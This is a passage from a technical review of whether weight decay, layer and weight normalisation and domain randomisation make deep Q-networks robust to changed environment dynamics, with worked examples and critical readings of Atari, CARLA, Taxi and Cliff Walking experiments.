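With $\lambda=0.01$, the weight settles at 50, whereas with a fixed target it settled at 99. Each shrunken estimate lowers the next target, so the errors build up. An agent with a discount factor of 0.98 and no penalty would reach the same value, so strong L2 regularisation can make a DQN undervalue distant rewards. With $\lambda=10^{-4}$, the weight settles at 99.

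Shrinkage can correct another error in Q-learning, which takes the maximum of several noisy estimates and so tends to select one that is too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 10 and each estimate is equally likely to be 9 or 11. The larger of the two averages 10.5, and shrinking it by 5% brings it to 9.98, which is almost right. If both actions are worth −10, however, the larger estimate averages −9.5, and the same shrinkage moves it to −9.03, further from the true value.

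Values on the cliff grid are negative, so an L2 penalty adds to overestimation there. Falls also become rare in the replay buffer as the agent improves, so the penalty has more effect on the weights that encode them. If the agent starts to fall again during training, the new data will correct the overestimation. But in cells that the agent rarely visits, it may last until deployment.

### DQN on altered Atari games

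Farebrother and colleagues trained DQNs on the default versions of four Atari games for 50 million frames, then tested them without further learning on nine altered versions that the games' designers had built in as modes. The regularised agents combined L2 at $\lambda=10^{-4}$ with *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. The table gives average scores over five training runs. For comparison, the last column shows scores for unregularised DQNs trained on the altered version itself.

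| Game version | No regularisation | Dropout and L2 | Trained on this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Freeway**, default | 31.4 | 25.9 | – |
| Faster traffic, with buses | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| The same, with harsher collisions | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Cars that change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| **HERO**, default | 9,034 | 6,506 | – |
| Start at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 |
| Start at a later level | 34 | 30 | 326 |
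| **Breakout**, default | 72.5 | 34.1 | – |
| Hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 |
| **Space Invaders**, default | 699 | 623 | – |
| Moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 |
| Moving shields and a wider ship | 140 | 146 | 699 |
| Hidden aliens | 179 | 290 | 518 |

Regularisation raised the average score in seven of the nine altered versions and lowered it in all four default versions. The gains are clearest in Freeway, where the agent guides a chicken across a road. The gains in Space Invaders are less certain. With moving shields, for example, the regularised score had a standard deviation of 221 between runs.

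A smaller gap between the default and altered scores can be misleading. In Breakout, regularisation shrank the gap from 29.1 points to 3.1, but only because it more than halved the default score. The score on the altered version also fell.

The Freeway results may overstate the benefit of regularisation, because Farebrother and colleagues chose the strengths of L2 and dropout using scores from two of the same altered versions. They tested L2 on its own only in this game. L2 helped in the version with faster traffic and buses but gave no apparent benefit in the version where cars change speed, while dropout helped in both. The gain from 15.8 to 20.6 therefore probably came mostly from dropout.

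That version is the closest of the nine to a pure change in dynamics, although the paper is inconsistent about whether its vehicles also look different. Most of the others involve different kinds of shift. Hidden bricks and aliens change the observations, and HERO's later levels change the starting state.

Regularisation was more useful when the agents could continue learning. After another 50 million frames on the altered version, agents that started from regularised weights outscored those that started from unregularised weights in all nine versions. In HERO from level 5, the scores were 4,105 and 497 respectively. In six of the nine versions, the agents with regularised starting weights also beat DQNs that had spent all 100 million frames on the altered version. This benefit is useful to developers who can retrain an agent, but it isn't zero-shot transfer because it requires further training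 on the altered version.

### New levels and changed physics

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether L2 helps agents on new levels with the same dynamics. Their game, CoinRun, generates levels in which the agent has to reach a coin without hitting an obstacle. They trained agents with PPO on 500 levels and tested them on others from the same generator. They tried L2 strengths up to $2.5\times10^{-4}$ and found $10^{-4}$ the most effective. L2 noticeably reduced the gap between training and test scores, more than dropout did.

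In one study, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training improved generalisation more than L2 or any other regulariser tested. This replacement amounts to adding a slip probability. The best L2 strength for PPO may not suit a DQN.

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) changed the dynamics in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but did not compare agents with and without an L2 penalty. They trained controllers for five simulated bodies and then altered properties such as mass, friction, gravity and wind. The constraints they tested included smaller networks and an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions varied. The table gives a score that sums returns as the changes in physics grow, averaged over 12 training runs.

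| Task | Standard PPO | Smaller network | Entropy bonus | Varied physics in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,114 | 2,316 | 3,272 | 2,233 |
| Hopper | 1,640 | 1,970 | 1,780 | 1,940 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,871 | 3,035 | 2,678 | 3,748 |
| Pendulum | 942 | 999 | 1,000 | 999 |
| Double pendulum | 7,014 | 8,032 | 7,437 | 8,174 |

Networks with 16 units per layer instead of 64 scored higher on average in all five tasks. In four tasks, they did about as well as standard networks trained with varied physics. The differences between training runs were often large, but the pattern suggests that constraining a network can help when the dynamics change. This is weaker evidence for L2, because removing units limits the functions a network can represent, while an L2 penalty may only rescale them.

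### Keeping the network able to learn

Researchers also study weight decay as a way to preserve *plasticity*, a network's ability to fit new targets. A DQN needs plasticity because its targets change throughout training. In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) found that networks can lose plasticity during deep reinforcement learning, and linked agents' tendency to memorise to the unstructured targets they receive early in training. Weight decay might help by letting the effects of those early targets fade. *Learning to Forget* (2026) applies adaptive weight decay to continual learning, where a network must keep learning as its data change.

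Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested other remedies on soft actor-critic agents trained with noisy observations or actions. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps improved final performance on the two harder of three tasks, and its relative advantage grew as the observations became noisier. But in the most difficult settings, the main cause of failure was runaway value estimates, not a gradual loss of plasticity.

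Regularisation can help prevent instability during training. *Application of linear regression and quasi-Newton methods to the deep reinforcement learning* (2025) added least-squares updates to DDPG, an algorithm that learns action values for continuous actions. The combined method needed regularisation terms to stop the weights from diverging, and scores on three simulated bodies tended to fall without these terms.

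L2 regularisation does not always help. In *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025), L2 penalties from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-1}$ consistently made a controller worse. The paper attributes this to constantly refreshed training data, which meant overfitting was not a central concern. The controller also used prediction and policy networks instead of a DQN's action values. These results concern how well agents learn and do not show whether weight decay protects a trained DQN from changed dynamics.

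### Penalties that are equivalent to robustness

Some regularisers provably make an agent robust. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the true environment can be any member of an *uncertainty set* around the nominal one, and the agent maximises its worst-case return. Derman, Geist and Mannor proved that solving some of these problems is equivalent to solving the nominal problem with a penalty (*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, 2021). Derman, Men and colleagues extended the method to deep Q-networks (*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, 2023).

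Let $\pi_s$ be the vector of action probabilities in state $s$, and suppose the reward vector there can be wrong by any vector with Euclidean norm up to $\alpha^r$. The worst such error lowers the expected reward by $\alpha^r\lVert\pi_s\rVert$. With two actions and $\alpha^r=1$, a policy that always takes the same action loses 1, while an even mixture loses about 0.71. Penalising the policy by $\alpha^r\lVert\pi_s\rVert$ is therefore equivalent to protecting it against these reward errors.

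Protection against wrong dynamics requires a penalty that also depends on the values. If the transition probabilities can be wrong by up to $\alpha^P$, the total penalty is

$$\alpha^r\lVert\pi_s\rVert+\gamma\,\alpha^P\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert\pi_s\rVert,$$

where $v$ is the list of all state values. An error in the transition probabilities can do more damage when these values are large.

The robust penalty does not contain the network's weights, and their size does not determine it. Doubling the weights and biases of one ReLU layer and halving the next layer's weights leaves every output the same but generally changes the L2 penalty. The two penalties can also push values in opposite directions. On the cliff grid, where values are negative, an L2 penalty tends to raise them towards zero, while the robust penalty lowers them further.

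Derman and colleagues trained their version of DQN on three simple physical tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, and then changed properties such as mass and gravity. It generally did better than an ordinary double DQN, though not when the pole's mass changed. It performed about as well as a DQN that solved the worst-case problem explicitly, and each update took about a ninth of the time.

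The equivalence may not explain these gains. Derman and colleagues used the same $\alpha^r$ and $\alpha^P$ for every state and action, so the method subtracts the same amount from every target in a batch. In a task that never ends, this lowers all values equally and leaves the greedy choices unchanged. In a task with episodes that end, it acts like a small extra penalty on each step. The gains may therefore have come partly from better learning. In the task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, the regularised agent scored higher even before the physics changed.

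## Layer normalisation and weight normalisation

An L2 penalty adds a term to the loss, whereas layer normalisation and weight normalisation change how the network computes its outputs. Layer normalisation and a stricter form of weight normalisation have both made many deep agents train more reliably. There is far less evidence that either makes a trained agent robust to an environment shift.

### The two formulas on three numbers

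Layer normalisation acts on the activations, the numbers that the units of a layer pass on. It takes the $k$ activations $h_1,\dots,h_k$ that a single input produces, computes their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and replaces each activation by

$$\mathrm{LN}(h)_i=a_i\,\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+b_i.$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The gain $a_i$ and offset $b_i$ are learned, and usually start at 1 and 0.

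The activations $(3,6,6)$ have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, so layer normalisation outputs $(-1.41,\,0.71,\,0.71)$. Multiplying the activations by ten gives $(30,60,60)$, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 14.1, and the output is the same apart from a negligible effect of $\epsilon$. Adding 100 to all three would not change it either, because the output keeps only the pattern of the activations relative to one another.

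Layer normalisation helps if the scale of the activations is irrelevant, for example if dimmer light shrinks every activation by the same factor, but it does harm if the scale carries information, such as how fast a robot is moving.

Weight normalisation acts on the weights. It writes the weight vector $w$ of a unit as

$$w=g\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

and training adjusts the length $g$ separately from $v$, which sets only the direction. If $v=(3,6,6)$, then $\lVert v\rVert=9$ and the direction is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$. With $g=9$, the weights are $(3,6,6)$ again. Multiplying $v$ by ten changes nothing, but raising $g$ from 9 to 90 gives $(30,60,60)$. Training is free to raise $g$ in this way, so weight normalisation on its own puts no limit on the weights.

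Weight normalisation constrains the weights only if the developers restrict $g$. With $g$ fixed at 1, the weights stay at $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$, and the unit's output before any bias cannot exceed the length of its input vector. Several recent papers use a fixed-length version and also call it weight normalisation, so their results may not apply to the version with a learned length.

### Limits on runaway values

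Layer normalisation limits how extreme a Q-network's values can get for unfamiliar inputs. In the example above, the squares of the three outputs add up to 3, and in general the squares of $k$ normalised activations add up to at most $k$. A ReLU can only make that vector shorter. With gains of 1 and no offsets, the value of an action therefore satisfies

$$|Q(s,a)|\le\sqrt{k}\,\lVert w_a\rVert,$$

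where $w_a$ is the vector of output weights for action $a$. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, give this bound without the factor $\sqrt k$, which is correct only if the normalised activations are scaled down by that factor.

They illustrate the effect with a small network trained on points inside a circle of radius 0.5, where the correct output is the distance from the centre. Outside the circle, the outputs of an ordinary network kept growing, while those of a network with layer normalisation stayed bounded. But the true distance has no upper limit, so the normalised network must underestimate it at points far enough from the centre.

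On the cliff grid, the cap is too loose to prevent a fatal mistake. Stepping off the far end of the brink has a value of −113, so the output weights for "down" must be large enough to produce −113. The cap then allows any value from −113 to 113 for stepping down in a cell the agent has never visited, so the network may still rate a fall there as harmless.

Layer normalisation can also make a network more sensitive to small changes. For example, it turns the activations $(5.1,\,5,\,4.9)$ into $(1.22,\,0,\,-1.22)$. Swapping the first and last activations reverses the signs of the outputs, so a change of 0.2 in two activations becomes a change of about 2.4. Fixed-length weights do the opposite, limiting how steeply the outputs can change with the input but letting them grow without limit as the input grows.

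### Weight size and the effective learning rate

Layer normalisation removes the scale of the activations, so the overall size of the weights that produce them does not affect the output. Doubling that layer's weights and biases leaves every Q-value the same but slows learning, as Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*. The gradient halves, and the doubled weight vector has to move twice as far to turn through the same angle, so under plain gradient descent the *effective learning rate* falls to a quarter. With an optimiser such as Adam, which largely cancels the change in gradient size, it falls to about half.

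The weights also tend to grow by themselves. Lengthening the weight vector doesn't change the output, so the gradient is always at right angles to the vector. A step in that direction makes the vector longer. For example, a step of length 1 from a vector of length 9 gives one of length $\sqrt{82}$, or about 9.06. The vector $v$ in weight normalisation grows for the same reason.

Lyle and colleagues trained an image classifier on random labels, which they redrew 500 times. With layer normalisation, the weights grew, the gradients shrank and the network did worse on later sets of labels. When they rescaled the weights to their original length after each set, which does not change the outputs, the network kept learning as well as a new one. A DQN can lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, in the same way.

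Lyle and colleagues found that the gradual fall in the effective learning rate was critical to value-based deep reinforcement learning agents, because the network can learn some parts of the value function only in small steps. Weight decay keeps the weights small and the steps large, which may be why it often hurts these agents. In a layer followed by layer normalisation, an L2 penalty changes the speed of learning but does not limit the functions the layer can represent.

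Layer normalisation can also revive dead units. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input normally gets no gradient, so it stays dead. If layer normalisation comes before the ReLU, each unit's activation affects the mean and standard deviation that the others use, so a small gradient still reaches the dead unit. Adam can scale this gradient up into a useful step.

### A stability result and its conditions

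A network trained on targets computed from its own estimates can amplify its errors. Suppose it has a single weight $w$ and values two successive states at $w$ and $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. An update on the first state, with step size $\alpha$, changes $w$ by $\alpha(2\gamma w-w)$. If $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, and 100 updates increase an error of 1 to more than 11,000. Updates on the second state would pull $w$ back towards zero, but the data may contain few transitions from that state if an older policy collected it.

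More generally, if the two states have values $fw$ and $f'w$, the weight grows or shrinks in proportion to

$$\gamma f f'-f^2.$$

In the example, $f=1$ and $f'=2$, so the expression equals 0.98. If normalisation keeps both features between −1 and 1, it is never more than $\gamma^2/4$, or about 0.245. The weight can still grow, but an L2 penalty slightly stronger than 0.245 is always enough to stop it. If $f'$ could be any size, no fixed penalty would always be enough.

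Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, prove a version of this for a network with a hidden layer. They divide the output of layer normalisation by $\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the width of the layer, so that its length is at most 1. They then separate the instability caused by the mismatch between the data and the policy from the instability caused by the curvature of the network. As the layer gets wider, the curvature term shrinks towards zero like $1/\sqrt k$. The mismatch leaves a remainder of at most $(\gamma L/2)^2$ for the final weights, where $L$ is the steepest slope of the activation function after the normalisation. An L2 penalty slightly above that level on the final weights, together with a small one on the earlier weights, removes the remainder. The average update then always brings the weights closer to a fixed point, and training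 converges.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The layer is wide enough. The theorem guarantees that a sufficient width exists, but does not say what it is.
- The activation functions are smooth, which excludes ReLU.
- The weights stay within a bounded region, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.
- The data come from a fixed distribution that covers every state and action, or from a process that settles quickly into a fixed distribution.
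- The policy under evaluation is fixed. The target uses the value of that policy's next action, not the highest value over all actions.

A DQN violates the last two conditions because its policy changes as it learns and its target takes a maximum. PQN, the simplified DQN that Gallici and colleagues built on this theory, also violates them, although their comparison of algorithms lists it as convergent.

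Values that converge can also still be wrong. In the earlier example of an agent that earns 1 at every step with a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is 100. An L2 penalty just above 0.245, about 2,450 times as strong as the one Farebrother and colleagues used on Atari, would bring the learned value below 4. Gallici and colleagues themselves advise using L2 sparingly for this reason.

On Baird's counterexample, a problem designed to make this kind of learning diverge, layer normalisation provided most of the stabilising effect. Adding a small penalty provided the rest, but the penalty alone made little difference. Layer normalisation without a penalty was enough in every other environment tested.

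*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) also credits layer normalisation with preventing runaway values in agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Its analysis does not cover agents that collect new data as they learn. Gallici and colleagues dispute its claim that layer normalisation is sufficient on its own, because their bound leaves a remainder that only the penalty removes.

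### Evidence from training

PQN is a DQN without the two usual stabilisers, a target network and a large replay buffer. It learns from many copies of the environment in parallel. Layer normalisation significantly improved its scores on ten Atari games, and PQN reached human level in 40 of the full suite's 57 games. These results are strong for a DQN without either stabiliser, and they suggest that layer normalisation is useful well beyond the conditions of the theorem.

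Studies of weight normalisation usually combine it with *batch normalisation*, which normalises each unit's activation across a batch of inputs, whereas layer normalisation normalises across the units for one input. Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025), in *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, added weight normalisation to CrossQ, a variant of soft actor-critic that already used batch normalisation. They rescaled the weights of two layers to length 1 after every gradient step, fixing the length instead of learning it. They also restored the target network that CrossQ had removed.

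They tested the agents on 25 simulated control tasks, with ten training runs per task and five gradient updates per environment step. Without weight normalisation, CrossQ's weights grew faster when it made more updates per step, and training became unreliable. Removing weight normalisation reduced performance more than removing any other component they tested. On tasks with simulated muscles, agents without it often learned nothing useful. These results support controlling the length of the weights in a network with batch normalisation, but they provide little evidence about weight normalisation with a learned length or, since all the tasks had continuous actions, about a DQN.

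Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026) filled part of that gap in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, working with PQN and with C51, a DQN variant that predicts the distribution of returns. Earlier work, including that of Gallici and colleagues, had found that batch normalisation could harm such agents. Palenicek and colleagues traced the harm to the choice of statistics. Batch normalisation can use the mean and standard deviation of the current batch or stored averages from earlier batches, and the stored averages lag behind as the agent changes.

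On 26 Atari games, C51 with stored averages in its targets finished training with 72% of the score of C51 without normalisation. With current-batch statistics in the targets, it finished with 147% and also beat C51 with layer normalisation. PQN's final score was 4.59 with current-batch statistics and 4.14 with layer normalisation, on a scale where 1 is human level. With a different loss function, both versions scored about 4.67.

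The same study increased the number of gradient updates per environment step from 0.25 to 12. Plain C51 and C51 with layer normalisation improved up to two updates per step, levelled off, and got worse beyond four. Agents that combined either kind of normalisation with fixed-length weights benefited much more from extra updates. With batch normalisation and fixed-length weights, the average score over training rose from about 1.3 to 11.5 times that of plain C51 at 0.25 updates per step. But the agents with fixed-length weights also used a learning rate that fell over time, and the others did not, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from fixing the length.

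Batch normalisation is also harder to deploy than layer normalisation. The best version of PQN computes batch statistics over many parallel environments even when it chooses actions, so its action in one environment depends on what is happening in the others. A single deployed agent has no such batch, so it would need stored averages from training, which may no longer fit after an environment shift.

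A mismatch between the two kinds of statistics can seriously harm performance even without an environment shift. In *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (Mohamad, Ponzio and Descombes, 2026), PPO agents learned using statistics from the current batch but acted using stored averages. In some environments, their rewards rose quickly and then collapsed.

Normalisation might also reduce the variation between training runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and soft actor-critic 100 times each on 59 control tasks. They measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a percentage of the possible range of scores. They then added layer normalisation, scaled the last hidden layer's output to length 1, or did both. Normalisation generally narrowed the gap or raised the median score for PPO, but for soft actor-critic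 the gap mostly stayed the same or widened.

Tuning may explain part of the difference, because Tanaka and Mahmood kept each algorithm's default settings when they added normalisation. Soft actor-critic is closer to DQN than PPO is, so the PPO result is weak evidence about DQNs. Tanaka and Mahmood trained 100 ordinary DQNs on each of five Atari games, and the gap in performance over training averaged 17% of the range, but they did not test whether normalisation would narrow that gap.

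### Evidence under environment shift

The most striking result for normalisation under a shift comes from *Normalization Enhances Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which added two modules, CrossNorm and SelfNorm, to agents that drive from camera images in the CARLA simulator. The agents trained in one type of weather and drove on the same map in six others, without further learning. The return is roughly the distance travelled along the highway, minus penalties for collisions and steering. The table gives averages over five training runs.

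| Training weather | Modules | Return in training weather | Return in unseen weather | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, cloudy sunset | No | 249 | 54 | 22% |
| Wet, cloudy sunset | Yes | 225 | 230 | 102% |
| Hard rain at noon | No | 249 | 18 | 7% |
| Hard rain at noon | Yes | 225 | 206 | 92% |

The paper's headline result, which combines the two training conditions, is a rise from 14% to 97% in the share of the training return that agents kept in new weather. Mohamad and colleagues describe this as a rise in success, but it does not measure the share of drives completed. The modules also lowered the training return by about 10%, which raises this share. Measured against the original agents' training return, the modified agents kept 88%, which is still a very large improvement.

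During training, CrossNorm swaps the mean and standard deviation of image features between images. If one set of features is $(3,6,6)$ and another has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 14.1, the first becomes $(30,60,60)$. Layer normalisation would remove this difference in scale, whereas CrossNorm exposes the agent to many scales, so results with CrossNorm are not evidence for layer normalisation. CrossNorm resembles visual domain randomisation applied inside the network. SelfNorm learns how to adjust the mean and standard deviation of each feature, and stays active after training.

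Tests of each module alone suggest that the disturbance during training matters most. For agents trained at the wet, cloudy sunset, CrossNorm raised the return in unseen weather from 54 to 183, while SelfNorm raised it only to 71, a gain well within the variation between runs. In a simulated walking task with a moving video as the background, CrossNorm raised the score from 682 to 829, while SelfNorm lowered it to 207.

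The modules increased scores by an average of 155% across six tasks with the easier moving backgrounds. But most of that average came from two tasks in which the original agents had scored poorly, and the gains in the other four ranged from 3% to 84%. These tests changed only what the agent saw. The weather in CARLA may have changed how the car handled as well as what the agent saw, but the experiment did not separate the two effects.

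Evidence on whether normalisation helps agents generalise to new levels is mixed. Mohamad and colleagues note that batch normalisation improved generalisation in Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun experiments but reduced performance on a benchmark based on the game Rogue, where layer normalisation did better.

Apart from Qian and colleagues' experiments with normalised DQNs in Taxi and Cliff Walking, none of these studies reports testing layer or weight normalisation on a trained agent after the environment's dynamics changed. Good results on new images do not show that normalisation helps in this case. Normalisation may remove the difference that a change in lighting makes to the network's input. But if only the slip probability changes, a DQN at the cliff edge receives the same input as before and takes the same step, whatever normalisation it uses.

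## The direct test on deep Q-networks in Taxi and Cliff Walking

Most of the experiments so far tested one or two defences at a time, on different agents and under different shifts. Qian and colleagues applied L2 regularisation, layer normalisation, weight normalisation or domain randomisation to the same DQN, and scored every agent by the rational risk gap. They predicted that all four defences would narrow the gap and that a larger shift would widen it. Their numbers support a much weaker conclusion than their claim that the results are "in full agreement" with these predictions.

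### Two grids and a training slip

Cliff Walking is the 4-by-12 grid from the earlier worked example. Taxi is a 5-by-5 grid with a few internal walls and four marked stops. The agent must drive to a passenger at one stop, pick them up and deliver them to another. Its six actions are four moves, picking up and dropping off. The agent loses 1 point for each step, gains 20 for a correct delivery and loses 10 for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. There are 500 states, given 25 squares for the taxi, five places for the passenger (the four stops and the taxi itself) and four destinations.

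During training, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one 10% of the time. In deployment there were no slips.

The slips change the rewards as well as the movements. A step along the cliff edge earns −1 in deployment but about −3.5 on average in training, because 2.5% of such steps end in a fall. The main theorem assumes that an action earns the same reward in both environments, so strictly only the corollary for changed rewards covers this experiment.

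The networks had a hidden dimension of 128 and trained for 5,000 episodes on batches of 64 transitions, drawn from a buffer of 50,000. The share of random exploratory actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first 3,000 episodes. Qian and colleagues repeated each setting five times.

Because both grids are small, they could calculate the true value of every action exactly, once with slips and once without.

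### L2 at five strengths

The table gives the average gap and reward for each L2 strength, with standard deviations. A smaller gap and a higher reward are better.

| L2 strength | Taxi gap | Taxi reward | Cliff gap | Cliff reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.34 ± 22.91 | −42.84 ± 7.83 | 206.67 ± 26.50 | −96.34 ± 27.72 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 15.06 ± 5.71 | −16.16 ± 7.53 | 150.13 ± 18.08 | −43.24 ± 15.60 |
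| $10^{-4}$ | 17.24 ± 5.66 | −18.08 ± 6.85 | 204.48 ± 24.52 | −41.86 ± 9.41 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 26.95 ± 25.04 | −13.54 ± 4.04 | 167.81 ± 12.83 | −41.74 ± 10.03 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 19.31 ± 6.79 | −15.02 ± 4.80 | 206.66 ± 46.32 | −41.84 ± 24.97 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 16.16 ± 5.55 | −22.18 ± 4.54 | 162.72 ± 16.84 | −41.18 ± 13.08 |

The strongest L2 penalty has the smallest gap in both grids, 57% smaller than the plain DQN's in Taxi and 27% smaller in Cliff Walking. With only five runs per setting, chance could account for some of this. Welch's test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, gives the probability $p$ of a difference at least this large if L2 had no effect. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five runs, $p$ is about 0.12 in Taxi and 0.006 in Cliff Walking.

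These $p$-values are too favourable to L2, because they compare the plain DQN with the best of five strengths. Multiplying them by five, a simple and rather strict correction, gives about 0.6 in Taxi and 0.03 in Cliff Walking. Averaging over all five strengths avoids having to select one. The gap then falls from 35.3 to 18.9 in Taxi ($p$ about 0.19) and from 207 to 178 in Cliff Walking ($p$ about 0.075). There is reasonable evidence that the strongest penalty narrowed the gap in Cliff Walking. In Taxi the evidence is weak, mainly because the five plain DQNs differed so much from one another.

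### A penalty too small to matter

More strangely, the effect of the L2 penalty does not vary with its strength in any orderly way. A strength of zero leaves a plain DQN, so the benefit should fade as the strength approaches zero. Yet in Taxi, a strength of $10^{-7}$ does almost as well as $10^{-3}$. In Cliff Walking, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$ barely change the gap, while the strengths on either side of them narrow it.

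The Cliff Walking rewards are even harder to explain. All five penalties raise the average reward by 53 to 55 points, whatever their strength. Yet in the earlier example of an agent that earns 1 point per step forever, a penalty of $10^{-7}$ would change the learned value by only about a thousandth of a percent.

Adam could be part of the explanation, because under Adam even a tiny penalty can move weights that receive no gradient from the data. Alternatively, the plain DQN runs may have differed from the L2 runs in something besides the penalty. Running the L2 code with the penalty strength set to zero would test this. If the average reward were still near −42, the penalty could not be the cause.

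The five averages are also closer together than would normally be expected from independent runs. They span about 2 points, although the standard deviations between runs range from 9 to 25 points. One innocent explanation is that every strength used the same five random seeds, so each group had the same lucky and unlucky starts. Welch's test would then be the wrong choice, and a paired test comparing runs with the same seed would be better. Qian and colleagues have posted their results with their code, which should make such a test possible.

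### Rewards far below the optimum

The best possible score in Cliff Walking without slips is −13, and the L2 agents average about −42. The Cliff Walking averages must come either from episodes with some randomness, such as training episodes, or from several successive versions of each agent. They cannot be the deployment scores of five finished, greedy agents, because without slips a greedy agent takes the same path in every episode. Each run would then have a single whole-number score, and the average of five such scores would be a multiple of 0.2, which none of the six Cliff Walking averages is. All 12 averages in the table are multiples of 0.02, as they would be if each came from 50 episodes, ten per run.

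An optimal agent would average about −21 if the episodes included 10% slips, and about −24 if it also explored 5% of the time. The L2 agents are therefore at least 17 points short of the optimum under any of these conditions, equivalent to about one extra fall every six episodes. The plain DQNs are more than 70 points short.

The Taxi agents also did poorly. A perfect agent averages about +8 without slips and would still average close to zero with slips and exploration, whereas the agents in the table average between −14 and −43. Qian and colleagues describe training as going well in every case, but none of these agents had come close to mastering its grid, so the comparison is among agents that all learned badly, some somewhat less so than others.

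Reward and the rational risk gap do not always improve together. In Cliff Walking, penalty strengths of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$ raise the reward by more than 54 points but leave the gap unchanged. Among the penalised Taxi agents, those trained at $10^{-5}$ have both the highest reward and the widest gap. Qian and colleagues report correlations between gap and reward of −0.32 to −0.56 within each setting. They call these correlations strong, but even the strongest accounts for less than a third of the variation.

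### Normalisation, randomisation and a second way of measuring

Qian and colleagues also compared all four defences with a 25% slip probability in training. L2 and domain randomisation narrowed the gap in both grids, and randomisation had a larger effect in Cliff Walking than in Taxi. Layer normalisation worked better in Taxi and weight normalisation in Cliff Walking. Qian and colleagues describe these results as consistent with those at 10%. The difference between the two kinds of normalisation could be real, but with five runs per setting it could easily be noise.

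This comparison calculated the deployment risk by averaging the agent's losses over the states that an optimal agent would visit, whether or not the trained agent visits them. The main version of the risk averages the losses over the states that the trained agent itself visits.

The choice of version can greatly change the measured loss. Suppose an agent has learned Cliff Walking perfectly with 10% slips and is then deployed without them. It takes the detour and loses 2 points. The optimal route without slips follows the cliff edge, so the second version is calculated from what the agent would do in each cell along the edge. In ten of those cells it would step up, away from the cliff, and waste two moves each time. The second version therefore gives a loss of about 20 points, ten times the actual loss.

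The same experiments show that a smaller gap does not always mean a better agent. Early in training, agents in Cliff Walking kept falling off the cliff, yet their gap was small. Qian and colleagues explain that falling ended the episode quickly, leaving few steps in which to accumulate losses. (In the standard version of the grid, a fall does not end the episode, so they appear to have changed this rule.) The gap grew once agents had learned to avoid the cliff but not yet to reach the goal, and it shrank again as they began to reach it.

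### Deployment as the easier setting

Deployment here is gentler than training, whereas developers usually worry that it will be harsher. The shift by itself could therefore cause only a small part of the gap. In Cliff Walking, an agent that had learned the 10% training grid perfectly would have no loss in training and a loss of 2 points in deployment, a gap of 2. In Taxi, the gap would be practically zero, because there is no cliff to avoid and slips give the agent almost no reason to change its route. Qian and colleagues measured gaps of 150 to 207 in Cliff Walking and 15 to 35 in Taxi, so nearly all of the gap must come from imperfect learning.

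A gap of 207 is very large for this grid. Stepping off the cliff loses roughly 100 points compared with the best action, so this gap is equivalent to the finished agent making that mistake in about two of the states it met per training episode. The agent met many of those states early in training.

If the gap is mostly learning error, a defence that narrows it has mostly improved learning. When Qian and colleagues tested different slip levels, they included a control with no shift, in which plain DQNs were trained and deployed without slips, but their comparison of regularisers has no such control.

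Regularisation can also do little to help in the deployment setting, because its supposed benefit is in unfamiliar states. The grid has only 37 usable cells, and an agent that explores and slips for 5,000 episodes has probably visited all of them many times. Removing the slips does not lead it to any new cells.

### One setting, two opposite predictions

To test whether a larger shift widens the gap, Qian and colleagues trained plain DQNs at slip probabilities of 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% and deployed them without slips. In the first version of the paper, they report that the gap clearly grew with the slip probability.

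Qian and colleagues' test of domain randomisation may have changed the same setting. The instructions they published with their code include an example of training with domain randomisation in Cliff Walking, which sets the training slip probability to a single value, 0.3. In a summary for general readers, however, they recommend "diversifying training environments", which suggests a range of values.

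If the randomised agents did train at a fixed 30%, the results cannot fully agree with both predictions. Raising the slip probability from 10% to 30% should narrow the gap according to the prediction about randomisation, but widen it according to the prediction about shift.

Drawing the slip probability from a range would not solve the problem, because a DQN without memory learns roughly the average of the dynamics it trains on. A probability drawn from 0–60% would have much the same effect as a fixed 30%.

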